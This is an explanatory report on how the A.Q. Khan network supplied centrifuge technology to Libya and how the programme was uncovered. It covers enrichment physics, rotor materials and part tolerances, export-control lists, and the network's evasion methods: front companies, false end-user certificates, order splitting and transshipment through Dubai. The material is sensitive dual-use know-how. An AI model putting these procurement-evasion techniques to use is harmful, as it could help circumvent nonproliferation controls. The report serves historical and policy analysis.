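# How the A.Q. Khan Network and Libya's Nuclear Programme Were Uncovered, and What That Suggests for Tracking AI Chips

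## Why uranium enrichment leaves a trail of purchases

The A.Q. Khan network was a group of suppliers, middlemen and workshops that the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan used to sell uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya from the 1980s to 2003. Intelligence services infiltrated its supply chain, and in October 2003 they arranged the seizure of centrifuge parts aboard the ship BBC China. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December, and the evidence it handed over exposed much of the rest of the network. The case also interests people who work on AI policy, because governments now restrict exports of AI chips (the processors used to train and run large AI models) and need a way to find out where the chips end up.

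The services could follow Libya's programme through its purchases because enrichment takes thousands of precise machines, and Libya lacked the industry to make them.

### From natural uranium to a weapon

According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), producing fissile material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. A state can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium. Natural uranium is almost all U-238. Only about 0.7 percent is U-235, the isotope that splits easily enough to keep a chain reaction going. A typical power reactor runs on uranium with 3 to 5 percent U-235, while a weapon needs 80 to 95 percent (Oelrich and Barzashka, *How a Centrifuge Works*). A weapon needs more because its chain reaction must finish before the bomb blows itself apart, and too much U-238 absorbs the neutrons. Specialists call uranium below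 20 percent U-235 low-enriched (LEU) and uranium at 20 percent or above highly enriched (HEU).

The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by weight. It uses uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which is solid at room temperature and turns to gas at about 56°C. Fluorine has only one stable isotope, so any difference in weight between two UF6 molecules comes from the uranium. The difference is three atomic mass units in about 350.

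A gas centrifuge exploits it with a closed tube, the rotor, which spins inside a vacuum at speeds that can exceed 60,000 revolutions per minute. The spin presses the gas outward with perhaps a million times the force of gravity. Molecules that contain U-238 crowd the wall slightly more, and those with U-235 stay slightly nearer the axis. For gas with no internal flow, Wood and colleagues give the size of the effect as

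α₀ = exp(ΔM·v² / 2RT)

where ΔM is the difference in molecular weight, v the speed of the rotor wall, R the gas constant and T the temperature. At a wall speed of 400 metres per second and roughly room temperature this comes to about 1.10, so the proportion of U-235 to U-238 is only a tenth higher at the axis than at the wall. At 500 metres per second it is about 1.16.

A slow circulation of the gas strengthens the effect. Heating one end of the rotor makes the gas flow one way along the axis and back along the wall. U-238 spends more time in the wall current and drifts to one end, while U-235 collects at the other, where a small fixed tube called a scoop draws off the slightly enriched gas. A centrifuge with this circulation typically reaches a separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

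A single centrifuge enriches uranium far too little for a bomb and holds only a few grams of gas, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade. Machines working side by side form a stage, which can handle more gas than one machine. Each stage passes its enriched gas up to the next and sends its depleted gas back down for another pass. Going from natural uranium to 90 percent U-235 means raising the ratio of U-235 to U-238 about 1,240-fold. Wood and colleagues put the number of stages at 30 to 40, even for early machines, which means each stage raises the ratio by 20 to 27 percent on average.

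The number of centrifuges needed depends mostly on how much enriched uranium the owner wants. Wood and colleagues modelled a plant of 5,904 centrifuges of an early Pakistani type, starting from natural uranium. With about 2,000 of them re-piped for the last part of the enrichment, the plant would produce more than 90 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for a few weapons.

The same machines can also make reactor fuel, and only the piping has to change. Oelrich and Barzashka estimate that a plant big enough to fuel one large power reactor could make enough HEU for about ten bombs a year, while Wood and colleagues estimate enough for dozens. An order for centrifuge parts is therefore not enough to tell whether the buyer plans to make reactor fuel or HEU.

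### The parts, and why they are hard to make

The speed of the wall governs the output of a centrifuge. In theory the maximum output rises with the fourth power of the speed, and in practice with something closer to the square. What limits the speed is the strength of the rotor: it bursts when its own weight, multiplied by the spin, exceeds what the material can bear. To a first approximation the top speed is the square root of the material's tensile strength divided by its density. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Engineering Considerations for Gas Centrifuges*, give about 400 metres per second for high-strength aluminium alloys and 500 for maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy. On the square rule, the change from aluminium to maraging steel raises output by more than half for a rotor of the same length. The two designs that Khan sold differ in just this respect. The P-1 has an aluminium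 rotor and the P-2 a rotor of maraging steel. (IAEA reports call Libya's versions L-1 and L-2. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects states' nuclear activities.)

Balance is the other main difficulty. No rotor's mass is perfectly centred, and some of the imbalance appears only when the rotor spins. As the rotor accelerates to working speed, it passes through critical speeds at which the imbalance sets off a natural vibration. At the lower critical speeds the whole tube wobbles in its bearings, and at the higher ones it bends, first into an arc and then into an S. Longer rotors separate better but reach the bending speeds sooner, and a rotor that stays too long at one of these bending speeds can destroy itself. Builders get past critical speeds by accelerating quickly, damping the bearings, or joining short sections of rotor with bellows, flexible joints that let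 the tube bend without breaking. Vibration was one reason the United States dropped the centrifuge during the Manhattan Project.

The remaining parts have their own requirements. The figures below come from the list of controlled nuclear goods that a group of exporting states had in force in 2003, which the IAEA circulated as *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2003).

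| Part | What it does | What makes it demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor | Spins the gas | High-strength aluminium, maraging steel or fibre composite; near-perfect balance |
| Top bearing | A ring magnet steadies the rotor without touching it | Magnetic axis within 0.1 mm of the geometric axis, or a very uniform magnet |
| Bottom bearing | A hardened steel pivot turns in a small cup | A damper beneath it has to absorb vibration |
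| Casing | Holds the vacuum and contains the fragments if a rotor bursts | Machined ends parallel to within 0.05 degrees |
| Motor | Drives the rotor from a ring-shaped stator | Has to run in step with its power supply, in a vacuum |
| Frequency converter | Turns mains current into the 600 to 2,000 Hz that the motor needs | Frequency steady to better than 0.1 percent |

Every surface that meets the gas also has to resist corrosion by UF6 and stay free of oil, even the oil in a fingerprint.

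Barzashka and Oelrich write that a buyer can get some of this equipment off the shelf, such as variable-frequency power supplies, vacuum pumps and vibration-testing rigs. In their view, the items a country may be unable to make at home are the high-strength material for rotors and bellows and the uniform magnets for the top bearing.

### Making or buying

In 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission studied who might build centrifuges. Its experts concluded that less industrial countries would need help from a more advanced one and would have difficulty keeping a plant completely secret, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, the Washington research institute that published the papers. The commission's staff recommended safeguards on centrifuge exports and controls on the uranium trade.

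The later record supports their first point. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and turned to illicit or questionable foreign suppliers, according to the presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*. Foreign help saved less time than one might expect. According to Barzashka and Oelrich, the shortest time any country has taken to develop the technology on its own is eight years, in the Soviet Union. Pakistan took six, even with designs from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company where Khan had worked. Drawings alone evidently leave most of the work undone, which explains why a customer would also pay for finished parts.

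Kemp (2014), however, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or any material that export controls could stop. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported that, by his count, fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources".

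Kemp's claim is about what a state could do if it settled for a simple centrifuge and took its time. The Khan network's customers instead bought a ready-made design and much of the hardware. His argument still limits what we can learn from their cases. Purchases expose a programme that is in a hurry or short of engineers, but a state that builds a modest centrifuge in its own workshops may leave very little for a foreign intelligence service to find.

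### Dual-use goods and export licences

Centrifuge makers draw on the same materials, machines and people as other precision industries. Gernot Zippe, the Austrian who did most to make the modern centrifuge work, recruited a German engineer named Busse in the late 1960s because Busse knew how to make maraging-steel tubes for missiles, according to ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. Busse later ran the manufacture of maraging-steel centrifuges for Urenco at the German firm MAN. Goods with both civilian and weapons uses are called dual-use items, and an exporter who sells them may not know what the buyer will use them for.

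The main exporting states coordinate their controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which keeps two lists. The Trigger List covers nuclear material and equipment specially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as the parts in the table above. Its strength thresholds for rotor materials are 0.46 billion newtons per square metre for aluminium alloys and 2.05 billion for maraging steel. These thresholds follow from the physics of the rotor. At ordinary densities for the two metals, the square-root rule gives wall speeds of about 405 and 506 metres per second, close to the limits that Barzashka and Oelrich give. The second list covers dual-use items, including flow-forming machines (which can press metal into thin, seamless tubes), machine tools, vibration test systems, and aluminium and maraging steel as raw materials.

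The group's dual-use guidelines, which the IAEA circulated as *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for Transfers* (2003), describe how governments should license exports. An exporter applies to its own government, and officials consider whether the goods suit the stated use, whether that use suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a history of clandestine procurement. Before approving the sale, they should have a statement from the end user of what the goods are for and where they will be used, and an assurance that neither the goods nor any copy will go into a nuclear explosive or an uninspected nuclear plant. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, it should also promise to ask before passing the goods on.

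Each of these steps relies on a truthful buyer or a suspicious official. The lists also have no legal force until governments write them into national law, which takes time. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule in the Federal Register (2014) adopted changes that the group had agreed in 2012 and 2013. Neither Pakistan nor Malaysia, where a company machined centrifuge parts for the network, belonged to the group. For Trigger List goods, a buyer's country had to have IAEA inspections covering all its nuclear material. Libya met that condition on paper, though suppliers were still supposed to refuse a sale that might contribute to proliferation. The group had not settled how to treat components, and each government was to "continue to seek a workable definition for component parts".

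### What inspectors could see before 2004

Libya had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a safeguards agreement, under which a state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and accepts inspection. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, describes what counts as a breach of such an agreement in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). The clear cases include diverting declared material, failing to declare material at the outset or after importing it, and starting to build a nuclear facility without telling the agency. These all concern nuclear material or the facilities that handle it, so importing rotor tubes, which contain no uranium, would not by itself be one of them.

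The Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement between a state and the IAEA, was meant to close this gap. Goldschmidt notes that where it is in force, the undeclared manufacture of certain listed items is itself a breach. It also gives inspectors wider access, so they can look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones. In March 2004 it was still in force in only 54 states, according to UN News' *Libya signs accord for enhanced inspections by UN nuclear watchdog agency* (2004). The IAEA announced that Libya signed on 10 March 2004, almost three months after renouncing its weapons programme. That same month the agency's Board of Governors formally found Libya in non-compliance, after Libya had admitted to many years of undeclared work.

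### Site, material and purchases

Inspectors were largely confined to what a state declared, but a hidden enrichment programme could still be discovered through its site, its material or its purchases.

A centrifuge plant is hard to detect from a distance. It uses about 160 watts per square metre, comparable to an average food-service building, while the older gaseous-diffusion plants used 10,000. Wood and colleagues conclude that infrared imaging cannot pick it out. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so hardly any gas escapes, and what does escape cannot be detected from more than a few kilometres away. A secret plant that started from low-enriched uranium could fit into a building of 500 square metres, slightly larger than a basketball court. Investigators therefore need to know roughly where such a plant is before they can find it.

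Uranium is more revealing, because it leaves microscopic particles that inspectors can wipe off surfaces and analyse. But inspectors have to get into the right building, and they can find particles only if uranium, or equipment that has held it, has been there. Wood and colleagues also want inspectors to monitor unenriched UF6 from production onwards, since a hidden cascade needs a supply of it.

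A buyer has to order centrifuge rotors, magnets and special steel long before any gas enters a machine. The orders pass through factories, freight companies and ports in other countries, where foreign services can look for them. The supplier states also remarked, in their notes on two other enrichment methods, gaseous diffusion and aerodynamic separation, that the number of items ordered can be an important indication of their purpose. The same reasoning applies to centrifuges, since a laboratory may want a few precisely machined tubes but is unlikely to want thousands. Libya's programme came to light through its purchases, when inspectors still had information only about its declared nuclear activities.

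## How the Khan network designed, made and moved centrifuge parts

In the 1970s and 1980s, Khan's first network imported European technology for Pakistan's own enrichment plant. The network that later supplied Libya took most of its methods and several of its members from that operation.

### Khan in the Netherlands

Khan grew up in Bhopal, India, moved to Pakistan in 1952 and left in 1961 to study in Europe, where he took a doctorate in metallurgy in Belgium. From 1972 to 1975 he worked for FDO, a Dutch engineering firm and subcontractor of Urenco. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007) describes what he could see there, drawing partly on Dutch government files released decades later. Khan translated technical documents on a German centrifuge called the G-2 and researched how to weld the cascade pipes for another, the highly secret 4-M. In Slijper's account, Pakistan's P-2 derives from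 the G-2, while the P-1 derives largely from two other designs, CNOR and SNOR, possibly with elements of the 4-M.

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that year Khan reportedly wrote twice to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. A Dutch security officer noticed that Khan asked questions outside his field. FDO moved him to another post in 1975, partly because of his suspicious behaviour at a nuclear trade fair in Basel that October, and he left the Netherlands by the end of the year.

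Accounts differ on why the Dutch let Khan go. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, has claimed that the Americans asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan in 1975, and not to act in 1986, because they wanted to follow him and learn more. Richard Barlow, who analysed Pakistan's programme for the CIA from the mid-1980s, remembers the Americans frequently approaching the Dutch about Khan and his Dutch supplier, without result. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, according to AFP's *Dutch Businessman Defends Nuclear Exports To Pakistan* (2005), but Slijper counts the case among several that ultimately failed.

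### Buying for Pakistan

In Pakistan, Khan set up the enrichment plant at Kahuta. The nuclear programme's purchasing arm, the Special Works Organisation, ordered from European firms, and Khan added private suppliers he knew personally. One was Henk Slebos, a Dutchman who had studied metallurgy with him at Delft and then worked for another Urenco subcontractor.

In the largest known Dutch deal, the company VDT exported 6,200 maraging-steel tubes to Pakistan between November 1976 and September 1979, with Slebos as a middleman. The tubes needed a groove on the inside. Slebos first took a sample to his former boss, who recognised the accompanying drawings as part of the centrifuge project and reported him. He then found a French firm to do the work, but it also worked for Urenco's Dutch branch, and two of the branch's employees saw the tubes on a visit in February 1979. Customs stopped a batch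 of 300 that September. Although VDT's managers had believed the tubes were for centrifuges, a court cleared the company in 1984 because nobody could prove that it had developed them specifically for that purpose.

Slebos's later deals added more layers between seller and buyer. In 1981 the Dutch electronics company Philips sold equipment worth 800,000 guilders (about €364,000) to OPAK Intertrade, a Swiss letter-box company that a Zurich tax adviser had set up for Slebos. OPAK sold it on to PAK Chemical, a cover firm for Khan's project in Islamabad. To hide the trade better, the adviser created a shell company in London to pose as the customer, while payments continued through a Zurich bank. Two years later Slebos tried to send an American oscilloscope through the emirate of Sharjah, shipping related parts separately to make interception less likely. Officials caught the oscilloscope at Schiphol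 airport. An appeals court gave him a six-month suspended sentence and fined him 20,000 guilders. He had testified that he carried on because he was short of money and realised that he risked a fine.

A refusal in one country did not always stop a sale. Dutch officials denied Slebos a licence to finance a Japanese lathe because they suspected the named buyer, the Punjab Fertilizer Company, was a front. According to his lawyer, the same company bought two identical lathes directly from Japan some months later. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reviewing a study of Pakistan's purchasing, described a system of embassies, front companies and false end users. It also cited Slebos's claim to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies.

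The goods could be quite ordinary. Slebos's 2005 conviction involved graphite, bearings, pressure gauges, O-rings and the chemical triethanolamine, all of which went to an institute widely believed to buy for Khan's laboratory (Slijper 2005, *Key Khan network middleman convicted*).

### Turning the network round

Khan began offering centrifuge technology to other countries long before he had finished his own buying. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), he offered it to a senior Libyan official in January 1984, but the official thought it too demanding for Libya. Iran became his first major customer in about 1987.

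*The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how the network slowly expanded from importing parts to exporting whole centrifuges, the means to make them and weapon designs. Albright and Hinderstein think Khan wanted profit and more business for his foreign partners, and was also motivated by pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls. He already had centrifuge drawings and suppliers used to discreet orders. By the mid-1990s he also had surplus P-1 centrifuges, because Pakistan had replaced them with P-2s.

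Surplus machines were enough for small sales, but Libya's order for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges required a manufacturing operation. Each machine has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about one million parts. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, gives the same estimate and describes the operation as Pakistan's procurement network redirected to sell for profit. The network decided to have the machines made outside Pakistan.

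### Who did what

The IAEA concluded that the know-how for Libya's centrifuges came from one source. Intermediaries coordinated the work and subcontracted the manufacturing. For the P-2 order, the agency traced components and equipment to entities in thirteen countries: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. These are places where goods were made or shipped, and their governments did not necessarily take part.

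Much of the sensitive information was electronic, so it was easy to copy and pass on. Albright and Hinderstein regard the library of designs and manufacturing manuals as the key to the network's success. With detailed instructions, a workshop could make parts on machine tools that were not necessarily on the control lists.

Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, was the network's main coordinator. He took over his family's company in 1985 and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory, where he met Khan and, through Khan, the European middlemen. By his own account, he began working for Khan in 1994 or 1995 and accompanied him to meetings with the Libyans from 1997. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian (2006) called him the network's "chief money man".

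Tahir's account comes from the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), which summarises what he told investigators. It needs some caution because Tahir was under police investigation and the police were defending a Malaysian manufacturer that the prime minister's son co-owned. Other sources describe the earlier careers of the people he named. *Pakistani Said to Have Given Libya Uranium* (Bonner, Smith and colleagues, 2004) covers the Swiss and British suppliers, and BASIC's *You rang, Dr Khan?* reports what South Africa told the IAEA's board about the network's branch there. The table combines these sources with Slijper's account and the later court cases.

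| Person | Earlier link to Khan or Pakistan | Part in the Libyan order |
|---|---|---|
| Friedrich Tinner, Swiss engineer | Export manager in the 1970s at a vacuum firm that came under scrutiny for shipments to Pakistan | Prepared parts such as safety valves and bought others from European companies |
| Urs and Marco Tinner, his sons | Through their father | Urs set up machines and oversaw production at the Malaysian factory; Marco's company imported some of the machines |
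| Gotthard Lerch, a German living in Switzerland | From 1985 ran a Swiss firm that ordered parts in South Africa for Pakistan | Supplied piping technology for the plant built in South Africa |
| Gerhard Wisser, a German in South Africa | Took Lerch's orders for Pakistan | Had the piping system built, and brought a flow-forming machine in and out of South Africa |
| Daniel Geiges, a Swiss in South Africa | None reported | Design director at Wisser's company; brought in the workshop that did most of the manufacturing |
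| Peter Griffin, British engineer | Worked with Khan from the early 1980s | Planned a machine shop in Libya, supplied a lathe and a furnace, and arranged training in Spain |
| Günes Cire, Turkish businessman | Delivered steel half-spheres to Pakistan, according to a Dutch newspaper | Supplied aluminium castings and a "dynamo" |
| Selim Alguadis, Turkish engineer | Knew Khan from the 1980s | Supplied electrical cabinets and voltage regulators |

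The evidence is stronger for some of them than for others. Wisser pleaded guilty in 2007 and named Khan, Tahir and Lerch as his partners, according to a US embassy cable published by Scoop as *AQ Khan Trial*. Geiges pleaded guilty a few months later. Marco Tinner said in 2004 that his brother had not known who the goods were for. But Albright and Rietz report in *Closing the Tinners Swiss Criminal Case* that all three Tinners, who had by then also worked for the CIA, admitted in 2012 that they had knowingly helped Libya's weapons programme. The German government could not substantiate that Lerch was knowingly involved, according to the Arms Control Association. For Griffin and the two Turkish suppliers, the details of the Libyan work come mainly from Tahir, and Griffin's son denied that either he or his father had done anything illegal.

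Friendship with Khan and profit are more likely motives for these men than loyalty to Pakistan. The Mail & Guardian reported that South African prosecutors alleged Wisser also had flow meters for UF6 made and delivered to India.

### Workshops chosen part by part

The network chose workshops by the materials and equipment each component required. In a study reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn in 2004, the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's research group in Washington, put the number of key workshops at about half a dozen.

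A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), machined aluminium parts. Its contract covered 14 types of component, at most about 15 percent of all the parts the network wanted for Libya. Turkish workshops imported subcomponents from Europe and elsewhere and assembled them into motors and frequency converters. South African engineers worked on the piping that would carry gas into and out of the cascades. The steel rotors were the hardest parts to make, and the institute had not found any workshop that had agreed to make them.

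Tahir originally planned to make components in Turkey with Cire, but in 2001 he took a contract to Malaysia instead. The network could switch machine shops for simple aluminium parts because it supplied the drawings and, through Urs Tinner, the expertise.

### Dubai

Finished parts went to Dubai under false end-user certificates, and the network repackaged them there and sent them on to Libya. Albright and Hinderstein write that most of the items found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some more than once. The city's free trade zone imposed few meaningful controls on shipments, and Tahir's company was nearby. A buyer in Dubai was also plausible to suppliers, and SCOPE's staff believed they were making oil and gas parts for one.

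The network could also change the recipient after the goods left the factory. In August 2002 SCOPE prepared a delivery note for Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai company that Griffin is believed to have once owned. The consignment went, on Urs Tinner's instructions, to another Dubai firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, so an investigator with only the delivery note would have pursued the wrong company.

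The network also stored goods in Dubai. Libya reached an agreement with Khan in 1991, but the UN embargo of 1992 helped prevent the deal from being completed, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen and received some of it, so goods meant for one customer could end up with another.

### The money

Iran paid about $3 million for two containers of used centrifuges in the mid-1990s. According to Tahir, the cash came in UAE dirhams in two briefcases, and the network kept it in an apartment that Khan used on his visits to Dubai. Cash payments like this leave no bank record. Libya, however, later gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, and the agency checked Libya's statements partly against payment and shipping documents.

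How much Libya paid in total remains uncertain. George Tenet, then the CIA director, recalled that his agency had put Libya's bill at $100 million and that the Libyans replied that they thought it was $200 million. The workshops received far less. SCOPE's contract was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the exchange rate of the time. Libya's bill covered much more than aluminium parts, so the two figures do not give the network's margin, but they suggest that the profit came mainly from organising the work and selling the know-how. Tahir said that Libya also paid for pipes that Lerch then failed to obtain in South Africa.

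### What the division of work hid

A subcontractor who saw only one drawing could easily miss what the part was for. Malaysian police showed photographs of the seized SCOPE parts to the country's nuclear experts, who said the parts could belong to many industrial or household devices. In the Dutch case in the 1970s, by contrast, people recognised the drawings and tubes because they already knew Urenco's work. Tahir told police that some of the network's suppliers, mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, were also believed to know that the components could be for centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein add that many companies had little reason, whether from conscience or fear of punishment, to check the cover story.

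Licensing officers had a similar problem, because each saw only a fragment of the order. One might see a machine tool leaving Spain, and another might see electrical subcomponents leaving for Turkey. Turkey and South Africa belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so companies there could import from other members with almost no checks on the final use. Malaysian law did not control the parts that SCOPE exported. So the network could buy inputs in countries with strict controls and do the work that could reveal their purpose in countries with weak ones.

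The network split the order by type of part, but its size was still visible. The cargo seized in 2003 included 2,208 casings. Most of the officials and subcontractors who saw such numbers did not know the P-2 design, so they could not tell what so many casings were for.

The arrangement also left the network vulnerable to exposure at a few points. Tahir attended the Libyan meetings, placed the Malaysian contract and arranged onward shipment, so anyone watching him could learn about most of the network. Goods from many countries were sent to Dubai. SCOPE shipped its parts there in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003, so an informed observer had several chances to follow the route. Many of the suppliers had also worked for Pakistan's programme, and Western intelligence agencies had been watching Khan since the late 1970s.

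Investigators could exploit these weaknesses only if they already had a name or a shipment to follow. Dubai handled so much legitimate cargo that a crate of aluminium parts would not have stood out there, and watching the hub did not reveal goods that had yet to reach it. South African police found the plant piping in September 2004, packed in eleven freight containers for shipment to Libya, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

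### Did Khan act alone?

In February 2004 Khan confessed on television to supplying Iran, Libya and North Korea, and took sole responsibility. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him. Pakistani accounts have since presented him as a rogue operator, and the government has denied official nuclear cooperation with North Korea.

Some of the evidence fits that version. Khan ran his laboratory with great autonomy and had become a national hero, so officials would have found him hard to supervise. The Institute for Science and International Security believed that members of the network had secretly removed the retired P-1s from Pakistan's programme. The manufacture of Libya's P-2 parts abroad is weak evidence for a private business. A state sponsor could have offered its own factories, but a government that wanted to deny involvement would also have had reason to work abroad.

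Sceptics suspect that some Pakistani officials knew what Khan was doing. Tahir said that centrifuges and UF6 flew directly from Pakistan to Libya, and it is difficult to take whole centrifuges out of a guarded weapons programme unnoticed. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, Albright said that the government knew of Khan's activities but "turned a blind eye" because its own weapons depended on him. The United States had confronted Pakistan about Khan more than once, but was unwilling or unable to share enough evidence to change its position. Slijper suspects that a trial would have discredited senior Pakistani politicians and officers, which would help to explain Khan's pardon.

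The uranium is weaker evidence than it appears. By 2008 the IAEA had traced the route of Libya's UF6 cylinders but could not confirm where the material came from, and RUSI's commentary attributes nuclear material for Libya to North Korea.

The Pakistani government's knowledge or approval of the sales may also have differed by customer. Albright and Hinderstein judge that the government most likely knew about or approved the sale to North Korea. North Koreans visited Khan's laboratory until at least 2001, and the two countries cooperated openly on conventional weapons. For Libya, the public evidence suggests that the government failed to control Khan and perhaps deliberately ignored his activities, but it does not establish that the government ordered or approved the sale.

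Pakistan passed information to the IAEA and let the agency submit written questions, but as of 2006 it had not let any outsider interview Khan, the best witness. He died in 2021. The answer also affects how much of the trade foreign intelligence services could have seen. Parts from Malaysia and Turkey passed through foreign factories and ports, but a centrifuge flown directly from Pakistan to Libya did not.

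## What Libya ordered, what arrived and what was missing

Libya is the main source for what it bought from Khan. In December 2003 it gave the IAEA a four-page timeline of its secret nuclear work, and inspectors spent almost five years checking it against equipment, dust samples, shipping papers and interviews with members of the network. The agency published its findings chiefly in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004), an update that August, and a 2008 report under the same title.

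The agency called a Libyan statement "consistent" with its findings if it could confirm the statement, and "not inconsistent" if too little information survived to confirm it but nothing credible contradicted it. It found Libya's account of its L-2 order "consistent", but found Libya's account of its dealings before 1995 and of the programme as a whole only "not inconsistent".

### First attempts

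Libya started work on centrifuges before it dealt with Khan. In the early 1980s a European expert began helping Libyan technicians design one, and he stayed until 1992 without producing a working machine. Inspectors later found a few unfinished maraging-steel cylinders that Libya dated to those years. They had the same diameter as the L-2 centrifuge, and Libya could not say where they came from.

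Libya turned down Khan's first offer in 1984, but talks resumed with another senior official in late 1989 and led to an agreement. In January 1991 Libya received design documents and some components for the L-1, but no complete machines. A committee of scientists began evaluating the drawings the following month, and Libyan authorities came to think the information was not worth what they had paid. The UN embargo of 1992 stopped the rest of the deal.

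Libya left all of this out of its timeline, which dated its first dealings with the network to 1995. The IAEA learned of the earlier contacts from network members in early 2007, and Libya filled in the history when the agency asked. Crail wrote in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* (2008) that the omissions did not point to any attempt to keep a weapons capability. But they do show how much the agency depended on witnesses outside Libya, especially as Libya said it had lost most of the paperwork from that period through repeated reorganisations.

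### The L-1 machines

In July 1995 Libya decided to revive its nuclear programme and went back to the network. In 1997 it received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more. According to the May 2004 report, the parts did not include the aluminium rotors or the magnets.

Libya completed its first successful test of a single L-1 centrifuge by October 2000, according to the IAEA's 2008 report. In May 2004 the agency had mentioned only two successful high-speed tests, between May and December 2002. These may have been later tests at a different site, because Libya moved its centrifuge work in April 2002 for security reasons.

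Before the move, Libya had begun to install three small cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. Together they needed 92 centrifuges, more than four times the number that had arrived assembled, and Libya had finished none of them when it packed them up. It said that it had never put uranium into any of the machines. (Inspectors did find enriched particles on some of the equipment, which the agency later accepted had come from abroad with the machines.)

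### The L-2 order

Two L-2 centrifuges arrived from Pakistan in September 2000. According to Albright and Hinderstein, one lacked the surface coating that protects the metal from UF6, so it could not be used for enrichment. Libya then ordered 5,000 L-2s and later raised the order to 10,000, along with the piping, vacuum equipment, drive systems and feed and withdrawal stations to run them. Albright and Hinderstein date the order to the late 1990s, but the 2008 report puts it after the first two centrifuges arrived.

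The table compares the main items Libya sought with what it had when it renounced the programme. The items came from the Khan network, except the conversion plant, which came from a Japanese company through a different intermediary.

| Item | What Libya ordered or discussed | What it had in December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| L-2 centrifuges | 10,000 | Two samples and a large number of parts, but no rotating parts for the 10,000 |
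| Equipment for the L-2 plant | A complete set | Some of it; a consignment of UF6-handling equipment never arrived |
| UF6 | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes |
| Uranium conversion plant | A plant with a stage for making UF6 | A plant without that stage, which had never run |
| Machine shop | Tools for making centrifuge parts | An extensive set of machine tools and furnaces |
| Weapon design | Not reported | Drawings of 95 to 97 percent of an implosion bomb, with instructions |

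L-2 parts began to arrive in quantity in December 2002. The network had obtained bases, motors, magnets and frequency converters for the order, but Albright and Hinderstein report that it had delivered no maraging-steel rotor tubes or bellows. Without rotors, Libya had little reason to unpack the parts, and IAEA inspectors found the boxes unopened in January 2004. This supported Libya's statement that it had not tried to assemble anything.

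The machine shop at Janzour, known as Project 1001, was meant to make replacement or extra centrifuges after the network had delivered the first 10,000. Libya also held compact disks with full sets of L-1 and L-2 drawings and manuals for assembling and testing the machines. Libyan engineers had trained abroad in welding, gas handling, machining and quality control, and on one trip to another African country they studied a complete set of supporting equipment for the L-2 plant. But Libya said nobody had given its engineers practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge.

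### Plenty of uranium in the wrong form

Libya had plenty of uranium. Between 1978 and 1981 it imported 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake (uranium ore concentrate) from Niger. The yellowcake contained 1,587 tonnes of uranium. Libya reported the 1,000 tonnes that arrived after its safeguards agreement took effect in July 1980 and had no duty to report the rest.

A centrifuge needs uranium as UF6, and Libya tried for years to obtain a plant that could make it. It negotiated with a West European company in 1981 and with a nuclear-weapon state from 1983, but neither effort led to a plant. In 1982 it also asked the IAEA's technical cooperation department for help producing uranium fluorides. The department declined, but it ran a small training project in fluoride chemistry in 1985.

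The Japanese plant came in modules, without assembly or operating instructions. It could turn about 30 tonnes of yellowcake a year into uranium dioxide, uranium metal or uranium tetrafluoride (UF4), the compound from which UF6 is usually made. Libya had also ordered the final stage, for converting UF4 to UF6, but the supplier did not deliver it. In 1995 Libyan scientists asked their government for equipment to make 15 to 30 tonnes of UF6 a year, but the government did not buy it. Libya assembled most of the modules in a Tripoli suburb in 1998, tested them without uranium in early 2002 and then moved them to another suburb for secrecy.

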